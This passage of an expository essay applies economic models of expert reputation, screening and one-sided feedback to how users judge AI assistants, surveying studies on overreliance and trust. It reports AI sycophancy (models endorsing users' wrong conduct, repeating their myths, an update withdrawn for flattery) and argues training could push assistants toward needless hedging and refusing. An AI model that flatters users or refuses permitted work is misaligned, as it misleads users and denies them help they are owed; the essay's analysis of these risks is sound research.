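A change in the analyst's type has the opposite effect to a change in the share's value. Rüdiger and Vigier remark that if her type changed over time while the share's value stayed fixed, traders would never stop screening her, because her reputation would never reach the threshold. They don't prove this, and it isn't obvious if her type rarely changes, since a long run of luck could still push her reputation past the threshold. But any break in screening should be short, because her reputation would drift back below the threshold as people became less sure that she was still the same type.

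These results narrow Rudiger and Vigier's 2014 claim that the market almost always learns in the long run whether an expert is good or bad. Their theorem assumed a bad expert who knows nothing and looks only one period ahead, and an asset whose value is fixed. The 2019 paper gets the same result for an uninformed expert who plans ahead, but the result can fail if either of the other two assumptions is dropped. If the bad expert knows a little, she may never be exposed, though the price still becomes accurate. If the asset's value keeps changing, she may never be exposed even if she knows nothing, and the price may not become accurate either.

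### Predictions that come true or don't

A low-ability adviser can be found out if the truth later becomes public. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) studies an analyst who can make one prediction about a future event, such as an election, and chooses when to make it. An expert may learn the result beforehand, and he speaks only if he has. A quack never learns it beforehand, so he has to guess. When the result becomes public at the end, a wrong prediction immediately exposes him.

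Whenever analysts make predictions on more than one date, the earlier ones are more informative. An expert who already knows the result must have a reason to speak now rather than later, so a correct early prediction must raise his reputation more than a correct late one. That reward would attract quacks too if speaking early had no drawback, but making a prediction lowers an analyst's reputation until the result is known, while the reputation of an analyst who stays silent slowly improves.

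The effects can be small. Take two periods, an event that is equally likely to go either way, a starting reputation of 50%, and an expert who has a 50% chance in each period of learning the result if he hasn't already. If rewards rise with the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert, the paper's equations give these figures:

- A quack makes a prediction in the first period 52% of the time, slightly more often than an expert.
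- The prediction lowers his reputation to 49%, while silence would have raised it to 51%.
- If the prediction comes true, his reputation rises to 66%. A correct prediction in the second period would have raised it to 64%.

Quacks take this gamble only if the very best reputations pay disproportionately well, as they may in markets with star analysts. If the final reward levels off as the odds improve, the pattern disappears and all predictions fall on a single date.

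A bad expert in the 2014 model has less reason to speak, because nobody ever learns whether he was right, so a lucky guess gains him nothing. Smirnov and Starkov's quack can gain from a lucky guess, but in this example his first prediction has a 50% chance of exposing him. A single public result can expose a bad expert, which might take dozens of trades in the share market.

### What carries over to AI assistants

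None of these models is about AI, and an AI assistant differs from a stock analyst in several ways that affect the results.

**Users ask unrelated questions.** The shopkeeper asks about password resets, and the next user asks about a rash. This case is closest to the share that gets a new value every period. The assistant's answers don't build up a one-sided record on any subject, so the threshold never rises, and Propositions 2 and 3 no longer guarantee eventual exposure. The main lesson of Proposition 5 applies instead, which is that a bad adviser can stay hidden when the questions keep changing.

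The guarantee is doubtful even if thousands of users ask the same question. In the model, a long record from a good analyst is such strong evidence about the share because the analyst receives new information each period. An AI that gives the same answer a thousand times may be relying on the same evidence each time. If so, the repeated answers would not give a sceptic more and more reason to think that the crowd had gone too far.

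The queue of users has no price, so nobody is rewarded for disagreeing with an overrated adviser. Under Theorem 1, an analyst who is never found out in a market with a fixed value must still give useful advice, but this guarantee does not extend to the queue. Users there may permanently accept an assistant that is right less often than they would be on their own, and they would never learn this from one another's choices.

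The thresholds from the share market, such as one third, don't carry over either, because they depend on what dealers charge. But a breakdown can happen without prices, as it does in the queue.

**Users' private signals may be very weak.** This is one of the conditions of Theorem 2, and there is some evidence that it holds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people got no feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. If signals are that weak, a bad assistant wouldn't need the analyst's careful mixture of honest and reversed advice, because users would have almost no private information for their choices to reveal.

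Everyone in the share market sees every recommendation and every order, whereas AI users mostly see only their own conversations. If nobody sees what anyone else does, cascades can't form, but each user also has to judge the adviser from her own few clues, without any screening by others.

What happens in between depends on what people can see. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population whose members can solve a task alone, accept an AI system's answer, or check it. When members share their beliefs about the system, those beliefs converge, but average reliance doesn't increase. When they see others using the system without checking, they check less themselves, and the whole population can tip into overreliance. Making checking visible reverses this. The simulations show what could happen rather than how people behave, but they fit the herding models,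 in which seeing what others do can mislead people who don't also see what those others know.

People can also learn from others' results. *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025) models students judging an AI assistant. In the model, some students use the assistant and see noisy scores, while others avoid it and hear about it from their peers. Those who avoid it settle on the right opinion sooner, because averaging over many peers smooths out the noise. This result is much more hopeful than the one for the share market, but it assumes that somebody marks the work, and nobody does that for much AI advice.

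The analyst is equally good or bad whoever listens to her, but an AI assistant may be good at tax and bad at security, and its answers may depend on who is asking. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they already believe. In its experiment, people ranked items for a survival scenario with an assistant's help. Those whose first attempts were more accurate got better advice, and the assistant repeated some of the errors people had made. One user's good experience is therefore weaker evidence for the next user, who may know less and get worse answers from the same system.

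Developers also update their models, which resembles a change in the analyst's type. Suppose that in the queue, before each new user, there is a 1% chance that the developer replaces the model, without telling users, with one equally likely to be good or bad. An accepted assistant's reputation would fall from 0.74 to below 0.7 after 19 users, and choices would become informative again. An abandoned assistant would also get another chance, but only after 46 users. This agrees with Rüdiger and Vigier's remark insofar as updates keep a breakdown from being permanent.

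Frequent updates may keep users alert, but they don't guarantee that users find out how good their adviser is. Evidence about the old model loses value with every replacement, so users may never become sure about the current one. Silva points out that in other models of reputation, where the public does see some evidence of performance, a changing type is one of the things that can allow an undeserved reputation to last.

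The bad analyst imitates a good one because her income depends on it. An AI assistant has no income, but its developer earns money from its reputation. If the developer trains the assistant on users' approval, the training will favour whatever users take for good advice. The assistant could then behave much like the bad analyst without calculating that it should.

It may not closely resemble the analyst's imitation. She has to copy a precise pattern and, in Theorem 2, keep her advice useful enough that doubters still follow it. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that balance, so Theorem 2 is only an analogy here. Smirnov and Starkov's results about timing are a looser analogy, because an assistant usually answers when someone asks. The result about the breakdown in the queue still applies, because it doesn't require the adviser to have a motive.

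## When results are seen only if the advice is followed

Most advice produces results only if somebody follows it, unlike an election forecast, which can be checked against the result whether or not anybody acted on it. If the shopkeeper installs a plug-in instead of the assistant's code, she may find out whether the plug-in is safe, but she will never find out whether the code would have been. This feedback is one-sided, because users usually get evidence about an adviser only when they follow its advice.

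In the queue of AI users, nobody learned which answers were right. Suppose instead that users have no private signals, and that whenever someone follows the assistant, everyone learns whether it was right. As before, a high-ability assistant is right 90% of the time, a low-ability one 50%, and a user working alone 70%. People therefore follow the assistant as long as its reputation is at least 50%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is high-ability by 1.8, and each mistake divides them by five.

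If the assistant's reputation starts at 55%, a mistake in any of its first three answers is enough to make people stop using it. Even after two correct answers raise its reputation to 80%, a mistake on the third lowers it to 44%. People then stop asking, so no new results arrive and the reputation stays there. A high-ability assistant has a 27% chance of making at least one mistake in its first three answers and losing all its users as a result.

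The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. The opposite mistake corrects itself. Users stay with a bad assistant that starts with a lucky streak, so they keep seeing its results, and the record of an assistant that is right only half the time will eventually fall below 50%.

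If users never see results, a breakdown can last forever, whether everyone follows the adviser or nobody does. If users see the results of advice they follow, a breakdown in which everyone follows produces evidence that can end it, but one in which nobody follows produces none. This one-sided feedback therefore protects users from bad advisers better than it helps good advisers whom users stopped following after bad luck.

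A user who still has many questions to ask has a reason to give the assistant another chance. At a reputation of 44%, its next answer is about 68% likely to be right, only two percentage points below her chance of being right if she works alone, and by asking she may discover that the assistant is good after all. A user with a single question would accept the same lower chance of being right, but only others would benefit from the discovery.

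### The honest mechanic who loses his customers

An adviser who knows that a bad run would drive people away may change his advice to avoid one. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a case where this concern for appearances destroys all the value of the relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the earlier paper's example, a car mechanic, in detail.

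Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic has made, but not whether the cars needed them. If a customer stays away, later customers have no new repair to observe.

Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one costs her 2, and the mechanic has a 1% chance of being bad. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines he sees and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. With these payoffs, customers would hire a mechanic until the chance that he is bad exceeded two thirds. Seven replacements in a row raise that chance from 1% to 56%, and an eighth raises it to 72%.

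Suppose a good mechanic has happened to replace seven engines in a row, and his next customer also needs a new one. If he replaces it, he never works again. If he does a tune-up, he proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does one. The tune-up is the wrong repair and leaves him 3 worse off today (he gets −2 instead of 1), but it earns him 1 from every later customer. By a formula in Wolitzky's lecture notes *Reputation in Markets* (2024), he will do the tune-up if he values each future customer at least 75% as much as the one before.

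The customer can work this out too. After seven replacements, she expects a tune-up from a good mechanic and a new engine from a bad one, whatever is wrong with her car. Either repair is wrong half the time and leaves her 0.5 worse off on average, so she stays at home. A good mechanic who has made six replacements will therefore do a tune-up whatever the car needs, to avoid a seventh, and the customer stays at home at that point as well. The same reasoning applies after five replacements, then four, and so on back to the first customer, who stays at home even though she is 99% sure that the mechanic is good.

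Such a complete collapse requires a patient mechanic and customers who always come back once they know he is good. If customers don't always come back, he may get some work, but Wolitzky explains that the value of this work to him still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient.

A good mechanic ruins himself by trying not to resemble a bad one, and customers avoid him despite their confidence in him. This is almost the reverse of the share market, where a bad analyst survived by imitating a good one and traders followed her despite their doubts.

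Ely and colleagues show that letting customers see how repairs turn out does not solve the honest mechanic's problem unless this information is perfectly accurate. An honest engine replacement still looks the same as a dishonest one. They trace the problem to two features of the market: customers can decline to hire a mechanic, and every action that would attract them might also be taken as a sign of a bad mechanic.

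It does help if enough mechanics always make the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation. In this example, customers would always hire if they thought there was more than a one-third chance that their mechanic was one of these. A small chance doesn't help much, because an ordinary good mechanic would still be tempted to prove himself.

Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can also be avoided when customers are long-term and everyone involved cares about the future. The owner of a taxi fleet, for instance, could put up with an unlucky run of new engines to learn whether the mechanic is good.

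But the client's patience isn't always enough. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2019), in *Our distrust is very expensive*, study a long-term client and an expert who has good ideas only occasionally, such as a scientist at a drug company. A fake never has any, so a quiet spell makes a real scientist look like a fake, and he starts recommending trials of compounds that will probably fail. If the client can gain only when the scientist waits for good ideas, the client never hires him, even when almost certain that he is genuine. This result assumes that the two would cooperate fully once he had proved himself. Bonuses for success don't solve the problem, but committing to a longer trial period can, because the scientist no longer has to prove himself immediately. The paper gives this as one reason why subscriptions may be a better way to fund online content than clicks.

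In a laboratory experiment, however, reputation seldom did harm. *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (Grosskopf and Sarin, 2010) varied whether newcomers could see a long-term player's past choices. When reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, people usually acted on that concern. The benefits of reputation were also weaker than theory predicts. The mechanic's collapse therefore shows what reputation can do to an adviser who plans far ahead, but it may be rare among people who dislike cheating a customer.

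### Risky advice leaves a record

The drug company's scientist recommends too much because silence makes him look useless. When silence doesn't hurt their reputations, advisers are tempted to recommend too little. Schulte and Felgenhauer (2016), in *Preselection and Expert Advice*, consider an expert who advises a client whether to carry out a project. If the client rejects the project, nobody learns whether it was any good, so a mediocre expert can protect his reputation by advising against it. This is more attractive the better his reputation already is.

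Their paper also shows how a client can change the advice she gets by checking projects herself. If she consults the expert only about projects she already finds promising, he can infer that she likes them and becomes more willing to recommend them. This offsets his caution, but it can also make him too willing, leaving her with worse decisions than if she had never checked.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, turn the same one-sided feedback into a simple rule. Their model runs as follows:

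1. An expert privately receives evidence about whether a risky project would succeed.
2. She recommends either the project or a safe alternative.
3. The client always accepts safe advice. He accepts risky advice with a probability that rises with her reputation.
4. If the project goes ahead, everyone sees whether it succeeds. Otherwise nobody learns anything and her reputation stays the same.
5. Her payoff depends on her new reputation, plus any bonus for success.

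She recommends the project only if she thinks its chance of success is above a cutoff:

*cutoff = loss from a failure ÷ (gain from a success + bonus + loss from a failure)*

If an adviser would lose 15 from a failure and gain 10 from a success, she needs to be at least 60% confident before making a risky recommendation. A bonus of 5 lowers the cutoff to 50%. The client's willingness to accept risky advice doesn't affect the cutoff, because she loses nothing when he rejects a recommendation. If he starts vetoing half her risky recommendations, she will keep making them at the same rate, and he will learn about her half as fast.

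The paper offers this as an explanation of why senior experts seem to play safe. But the explanation depends on the added assumption that as an expert's reputation rises, the penalty for failure grows relative to the reward for success. This is plausible for someone with a lot to lose, though Lukyanov and Vlasova also give examples where the opposite happens.

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) derives a bias towards caution without assuming that failure hurts more than success helps. In its model, no one, including the expert, knows her ability at first, and the organisation carries out whatever risky projects she recommends. In the paper's numerical example, the organisation gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure, so it wants every project with at least a 50% chance of success.

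If she follows that rule, her recommendations include some projects she is very sure about, and 62.5% of all her recommendations succeed. A success raises her reputation from 50% to 56%, and a failure lowers it to 40%. Averaged over all her recommendations, these changes cancel out. But if she recommends a project with only a 50% chance of success, her expected reputation is 48%, while recommending the safe option would keep it at 50%. Her expected reputation falls because observers judge the result as if the project were typical of her recommendations, when she knows it is weaker than most.

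She therefore recommends a project only when she is at least about 52.5% confident, so she recommends 45% of projects instead of 50%. One worthwhile project in ten never gets proposed, and nobody notices because an unproposed project has no result.

Lukyanov and colleagues show that an organisation can reduce the expert's caution more cheaply by paying her after a failure than by paying a bonus for success. Most success bonuses go to strong projects, which she would have recommended anyway. Failures are more common among the borderline projects, where the organisation wants to change her mind. In their example, compensation after failure costs 39% less than a success bonus with the same effect. The compensation needn't be cash, since a promise not to demote her over a reasonable recommendation would have the same effect. Even so, the organisation should never remove all her caution, because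 a project with exactly a 50% chance of success is worth nothing on average and there is no point in paying her to recommend it.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the expert knows her own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues cite Chen's finding that experts who privately know their ability may take too many risks rather than too few.

Training could give an AI assistant a similar bias, even though it has no career to protect. If developers penalise visible mistakes and can't see what users lose when the assistant hedges or refuses, training will push it towards hedging and refusing. Developers could provide the equivalent of protection after failure by grading each answer on whether it was reasonable given the information available, even if it turned out badly.

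### When careful clients silence an expert

The result of a project also depends on how well the client carries out the advice. If the shopkeeper pastes in half the assistant's code and skips the settings, a failure is little evidence against the assistant. A failure is harder to blame on her if she follows every instruction.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, examine how this affects the supply of advice. An expert assesses a series of projects. When her assessment is favourable, she can release or withhold a certificate that the client needs to go ahead. If she releases it, the client decides how much effort to put in. Success requires both a good project and enough effort, and everyone sees the result but not the effort.

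Say that a high-ability expert's assessments are right 90% of the time and a low-ability expert's 60%, and that her reputation is 50%. The paper's formulas give these reputations after a certified project:

| Client's effort | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 46% |
| 80% | 60% | 35% |

A success always proves that the project was good, so it improves the adviser's reputation by the same amount however hard the client worked. A failure damages her reputation more when the client worked hard.

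Now suppose that effort becomes easier for the client, perhaps because he has better tools. He works harder and the project is more likely to succeed. The expert likes this because she cares about her clients' gains as well as her own income. But her future wages depend on her reputation, and a failure now puts more of those wages at risk. If she dislikes risk enough and cares enough about her wages, she withholds the certificate. Her reputation then stays the same, so she faces the same choice each time and never gives advice, though she would have if effort had not become easier.

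Lowering the fixed cost of starting a project can't have this effect, because it doesn't change how hard the client works or what can be learned from a failure. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that the reversal is possible, in cases that may involve strong risk aversion, but they don't claim that it is common.

An expert can also become cautious after a success. In one constructed example, a success raises an expert's reputation into a range where she prefers to protect it by no longer giving advice. In that example, an expert with high ability but a middling reputation is certain never to prove herself.

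In an extension of the model, the expert also does routine work, and reports on it occasionally become public. This outside evidence ensures that the public eventually learns her ability, however rare the reports are. But if a report appears in one period out of a hundred, an expert who has stopped advising takes at least a hundred periods on average to start again, and her clients never recover what they lost in the meantime.

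### Advice that nobody can judge afterwards

In most of these models, people who follow advice can at least use the result to judge it, but with a credence good they may not be able to. A car that runs well with a new engine might have run just as well after a tune-up. The result shows that the repair was enough, but not that it was necessary, so a mechanic can sell unnecessary repairs to customers who leave satisfied.

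Much AI advice is like this, including the code for the shopkeeper's page. If an assistant tells a man with a rash to see a doctor, and the rash clears up with the cream she prescribes, he still doesn't know whether it would have gone away by itself. A contract clause that an assistant adds may never be tested in court.

Some bad AI advice is easy to catch, such as a spreadsheet formula that gives the wrong total or a recipe for a dessert that doesn't set. But users can judge many answers only in part. They may be able to tell whether a web page built by an assistant works, but not whether it is secure. If they keep whichever assistant does better on the part they can judge, they will select for pages that work, whether or not those pages are secure.

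When everybody follows the advice, users can normally see its results and learn whether it was good. This advantage disappears for credence goods, whose quality users can't judge even after using them, so users can rely on a bad assistant for years without producing the evidence that would expose it.

### Tests that a guesser can pass

Designing a test that only real experts pass is hard, even when the truth always comes out. Silva summarises a line of research that Foster and Vohra began in 1998. Its general finding is that if a real expert can pass a test with some probability whatever the world is like, someone who knows nothing can pass it with the same probability.

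For tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts, game theory explains this by treating the test as a game between the forecaster and the weather. If he knew the true chances of rain, he could pass by reporting them, so he has a strategy that passes for every possible pattern of weather. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that some random mixture of strategies works just as well against all patterns, and he can use it without knowing which one he faces.

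In Silva's example, a forecaster states the chance of rain tomorrow. He passes if he says 50% or more and it rains, or if he says less and it stays dry. An ignorant forecaster who picks a number at random passes half the time. An expert who knows the chance is 90% passes 90% of the time. But when the chance is 50%, the expert also passes only half the time, so in the worst case the test does not distinguish him from the ignorant forecaster.

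But the worst case is a harsh standard. If every chance of rain from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the expert passes 75% of the time on average. If the odds that the forecaster is an expert start out even, a pass then raises that probability to 60% and a failure lowers it to 33%. The impossibility result doesn't apply to a user who is willing to say what good and bad advisers look like, because it covers only testers who assume nothing about how much a real expert would know.

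As an alternative to tests, economists have proposed contracts that only a good adviser would accept. Suppose a client pays an adviser 1 for each correct answer and charges 4 for each mistake. An adviser who is right 90% of the time gains 0.5 per answer on average, and one who is right 70% of the time loses 0.5. If advisers know their own accuracy, the bad one turns the contract down, and the client learns that he is bad without checking any answers in advance.

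When the chance of rain is exactly 50%, a real expert would refuse such a bet too, and any contract generous enough to attract him would also attract a guesser. So a contract can screen out guessers only if the client is prepared to lose experts who know nothing useful, which seems a small loss. The adviser must also be able to pay when he is wrong, whereas the bonuses that failed in the study by Deb and colleagues went only from the client to the expert. For an AI assistant, the developer would have to pay, much as a manufacturer honours a warranty, and somebody would still have to establish which answers were wrong.

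### How many checked answers it takes

Suppose a user checks an assistant's answers to find out whether it is a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a mediocre one, which is right 70% of the time. She starts with even odds and wants to reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. By Bayes' rule, each correct answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by 9/7, or about 1.29, and each mistake divides them by three.

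If the assistant is good, the user will typically need about 25 checked answers. Nine out of ten will raise the odds that it is good and one will lower them, so the odds rise by an average of about 0.116 per answer on a logarithmic scale. They have to move by 2.94 (the natural logarithm of 19). If the assistant is bad, the odds fall by an average of about 0.154 per answer, and she will need about 19 answers.

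This is not much if she checks every answer. But if she checks one in twenty, 25 checks take about 500 uses and 19 take about 400. At five questions a day, she would need around 100 days to confirm that a good assistant is good, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The number of checks needed rises quickly as the two assistants get closer in accuracy. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 270 checked answers if the assistant is good and 240 if it is bad, or around 5,000 uses at the same rate of checking. Unreliable checks also raise the number. If her verdicts are wrong one time in five, telling 90% from 70% takes about 90 checks instead of 25. With credence goods, where her verdict may be little better than a guess, the number can become too large to reach in practice.

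It also matters which answers she checks. If she checks only those that look suspicious, the assistant will seem worse than it is, and if she checks only those she followed, her feedback will be one-sided. A random sample avoids both problems if it includes advice she rejected. Finding out whether the code she didn't use was safe takes extra work, but it is the only way to discover that she has abandoned a good assistant.

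Each user needs to do much less checking if users share their results. If 500 people each use the assistant once and one in twenty publishes a reliable check, they produce as much evidence as one person does in 500 uses. Published checks would also reach people who had stopped using the assistant, and could restart learning after a reputational cascade. A developer could run 25 checks in minutes using questions it already knows the answers to, but the result would apply to the shopkeeper only if those questions were as hard as hers.

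## When users judge advice by whether it agrees with them

Each person in the queue of AI users had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The shopkeeper got hers by asking about sales tax, which she knows well enough to catch a mistake. People don't know the answer to most questions they bring to an assistant, but they often have an opinion. They can check whether the assistant's answer agrees with that opinion and whether it sounds fluent, polite or confident. These impressions help expose a bad adviser only if good and bad advisers produce them at different rates.

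### When agreement is good evidence

Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question after making up her own mind. A high-ability assistant is right 90% of the time and a low-ability one 60%, and their errors are independent of hers. She and the assistant agree if both are right or both are wrong. The table shows how often they agree and what the assistant's reputation with her should then be if it started at 50%.

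| How often the user is right | Agrees with a high-ability assistant | Agrees with a low-ability assistant | Reputation after agreement | Reputation after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 59% | 30% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 53% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% | 44% | 37% | 57% |

A user who knows the subject learns something about an assistant's reliability when it agrees with her, and more when it disagrees. If she is only guessing, she learns nothing either way, although hearing her guess repeated may feel just as reassuring. Where most people believe a myth, a user might be right only 20% of the time. Agreement should then lower her opinion of the assistant, but she will count it in the assistant's favour because she doesn't know she believes a myth.

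Agreement is better evidence when a question has many possible answers, because two independent mistakes are rarely the same. If there are ten options and mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a user who is right only half the time learns as much from agreement as the 90% user does on a yes-or-no question. For example, if the shopkeeper and the assistant both arrive at the same sales-tax threshold, they are probably both right.

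This assumes that the user's errors and the assistant's are independent. If she picked up a myth from the same websites that the assistant learned from, they will make the same mistake. An assistant can also remove the independence by repeating whatever the user has told it. Suppose a low-ability assistant does this half the time with the 90% user, and otherwise answers as before. It then agrees with her 79% of the time, almost as often as an honest high-ability assistant, so she learns almost nothing from its agreement.

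### Why a source would slant towards its audience

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, show that news outlets have a reason to repeat their readers' opinions even when the readers are rational. In their model, some outlets always learn the truth and report it, while ordinary outlets have imperfect information and choose what to print. A reader who thinks something probably happened should expect a well-informed outlet to report that it did. An outlet therefore gains reputation when it confirms her opinion and loses some when it contradicts her.

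Suppose a reader is 75% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and thinks an outlet is equally likely to be strong, with information that is always right, or weak, with information that is right 80% of the time. If weak outlets reported honestly, they would say yes 65% of the time, compared with 75% for strong ones. A yes would therefore raise the reader's estimate that the outlet is strong from 50% to 54%, and a no would lower it to 42%. A weak outlet whose information points to no would have a better reputation if it printed yes.

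A weak outlet can't turn every no finding into a yes, because then only strong outlets would say no, and a no would prove an outlet's quality. If readers never learn the truth, the equilibrium is for weak outlets also to say yes 75% of the time, which they can do by reporting all their yes findings honestly and turning two in seven of their no findings into yes. The low-ability analyst in the share market hid her low ability in the same way, except that she matched the trend of a good analyst's recommendations, while the outlet matches the reader's expectations.

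A weak outlet that slants its reports in this way is still right 79% of the time, so checking its average accuracy would hardly reveal the slant. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 86% on questions where the reader is already right, but falls from 80% to 57% where she is wrong, which is where she most needs the outlet. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that such bias can leave everyone in the market worse off, including the outlets.

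Later evidence reduces the slant because it can expose an outlet that printed the wrong answer. In this example, if readers learn the truth 30% of the time, a weak outlet changes 18% of its "no" findings to "yes", instead of 29%. If they learn it at least 60% of the time, the outlet reports everything honestly. Slanting should therefore be worst for advice that nobody can check afterwards.

A subordinate can have a similar incentive even when he isn't hiding low ability. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers firms where supervisors judge workers subjectively. A supervisor with no objective measure of a worker's findings can compare them with her own. This encourages him to research carefully, since both are trying to find out the same thing, but it also encourages him to find out what she thinks.

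Suppose a user asks her adviser how many days a job will take. He estimates 100 from his research, but hears a rumour that she expects 140. If she pays him for coming close to her estimate, he does best to give his best guess at it. That guess is 127 if his research, her research and the rumour about her estimate all have errors of the same typical size. Without the rumour, he would have said 100, because his own finding would have been his best guess at hers.

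Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform makes centralised decisions more likely. Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute that firms must choose between effort and honesty, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a suitably designed contract can secure both.

The example also suggests a simpler remedy, which is for the supervisor to keep her opinion to herself. The shopkeeper can likewise ask which of two ways of storing passwords is safer, rather than asking the assistant to confirm that hers is safe. The assistant can't tailor its answer to an opinion it can't detect, although her wording or their earlier conversation may still reveal it.

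When developers train an assistant on the approval of people who like to be agreed with, they can unintentionally teach it to agree with users whether or not they are right. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

### What people go by when they can't check

Evidence that people use agreement in this way dates from before chatbots became common. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied how people decide whether to rely on a prediction model when they know little about its performance. In three randomized experiments, they found that people's reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This effect changed once people saw figures for the model's overall performance, and it also depended on how confident people were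 when they disagreed with the model.

Judging advice by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure is a sensible shortcut for people who are usually right in those cases, which puts them near the top row of the table. If they are sure of a myth, the same shortcut leads them to the worse model. The shortcut is also riskier with a chatbot than with an ordinary prediction model, because the ordinary model makes its prediction without access to the user's opinion.

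The tone of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 450 participants to measure how much people rely on language models. When a model opened with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!", people saw it as more competent and relied on its answers 30% more. They also relied on models 10% more for questions that involved calculations.

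A developer can put a polite opening in front of any answer, right or wrong, so politeness is not evidence of ability. Expressed confidence could be better evidence if a model is right more often when it expresses more confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's level of confidence affects what people believe, but a user without feedback cannot learn whether that confidence is justified.

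A professional tone also sways people. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults personal finance advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. For each scenario, the figures, main reasoning and recommendation stayed the same. The advice was labelled with the correct source, the wrong source or no source.

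Style affected people's judgements more broadly than labels did, and participants still preferred the planner's style when they saw no label. This weakens the case for labelling advice as AI-generated to make people judge it more carefully, because a language model can write like a planner without a planner's training, and readers see that style whatever the label. However, the study measured how much people intended to rely on advice in hypothetical financial decisions, not real ones.

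### Whether users prefer an adviser who takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people favour a flattering assistant. The study first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users say they have done. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. When the models took a clear position on statements about harmful conduct, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

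Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a supportive or critical chatbot over eight turns.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, or about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where people rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right.

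Cheng and colleagues report that users rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher across the experiments. In the live chat and one of the two imagined-quarrel experiments, trust was 6% to 9% higher and people were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions, which in the live chat was a difference of about 0.6 points out of seven. These effects were smaller than the effect on people's opinion of themselves.

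Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, those who thought the source was more objective were also more influenced by it. Some participants in that experiment were told that a human had written the reply, and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the flattery affected their view of the quarrel just as much. A user can therefore be wary of AI advice in general and still fail to notice when an assistant is merely agreeing with her.

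These results are a limited guide to what people do over time, because the experiments measured only what people intended after a single exchange, and people who intend to return may not do so. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took "neutral" replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so the critical chatbot may sometimes have been the one giving bad advice.

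The experiment by Park and colleagues seems at first to point the other way. Before choosing among the three AI advisers, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and read each adviser's replies to eight dilemmas. For instance, a participant who values kindness above achievement must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work:

- One adviser recommends the party because going shows that she cares about her friend.
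- Another recommends the party because going will help her reputation.
- A third recommends staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending herself.

Participants chose the third adviser, which shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision, 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that shared both 31% of the time and the one that shared only the decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to show them an alternative based on values they already hold.

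The same figures can be read in a less flattering way. The two advisers that recommended the party together received 60% of the choices, while anyone inclined to stay at home had only one adviser that agreed with them. The study also inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some people who chose the "opposing" adviser may already have agreed with it. When participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, the third adviser lost its lead and none was consistently ahead.

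Both studies could still be right, because one covered advice sought before a decision and the other covered advice sought after one. People who are still deciding may want to hear the case for the other option, while someone who has already quarrelled with a friend may want to hear that she did nothing wrong. If so, agreement should distort people's judgement of an adviser most when they ask about something they have already done.

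### When many users share the same mistake

In the queue of AI users, private signals were weak but tended to favour the better assistant. Suppose instead that 70% of users believe a myth, and that each user treats an assistant's agreement with her as a favourable signal. An assistant that repeats the myth then gets favourable signals from 70% of users, the same rate as the high-ability assistant before, while one that corrects it gets them from 30%, the same rate as the low-ability assistant.

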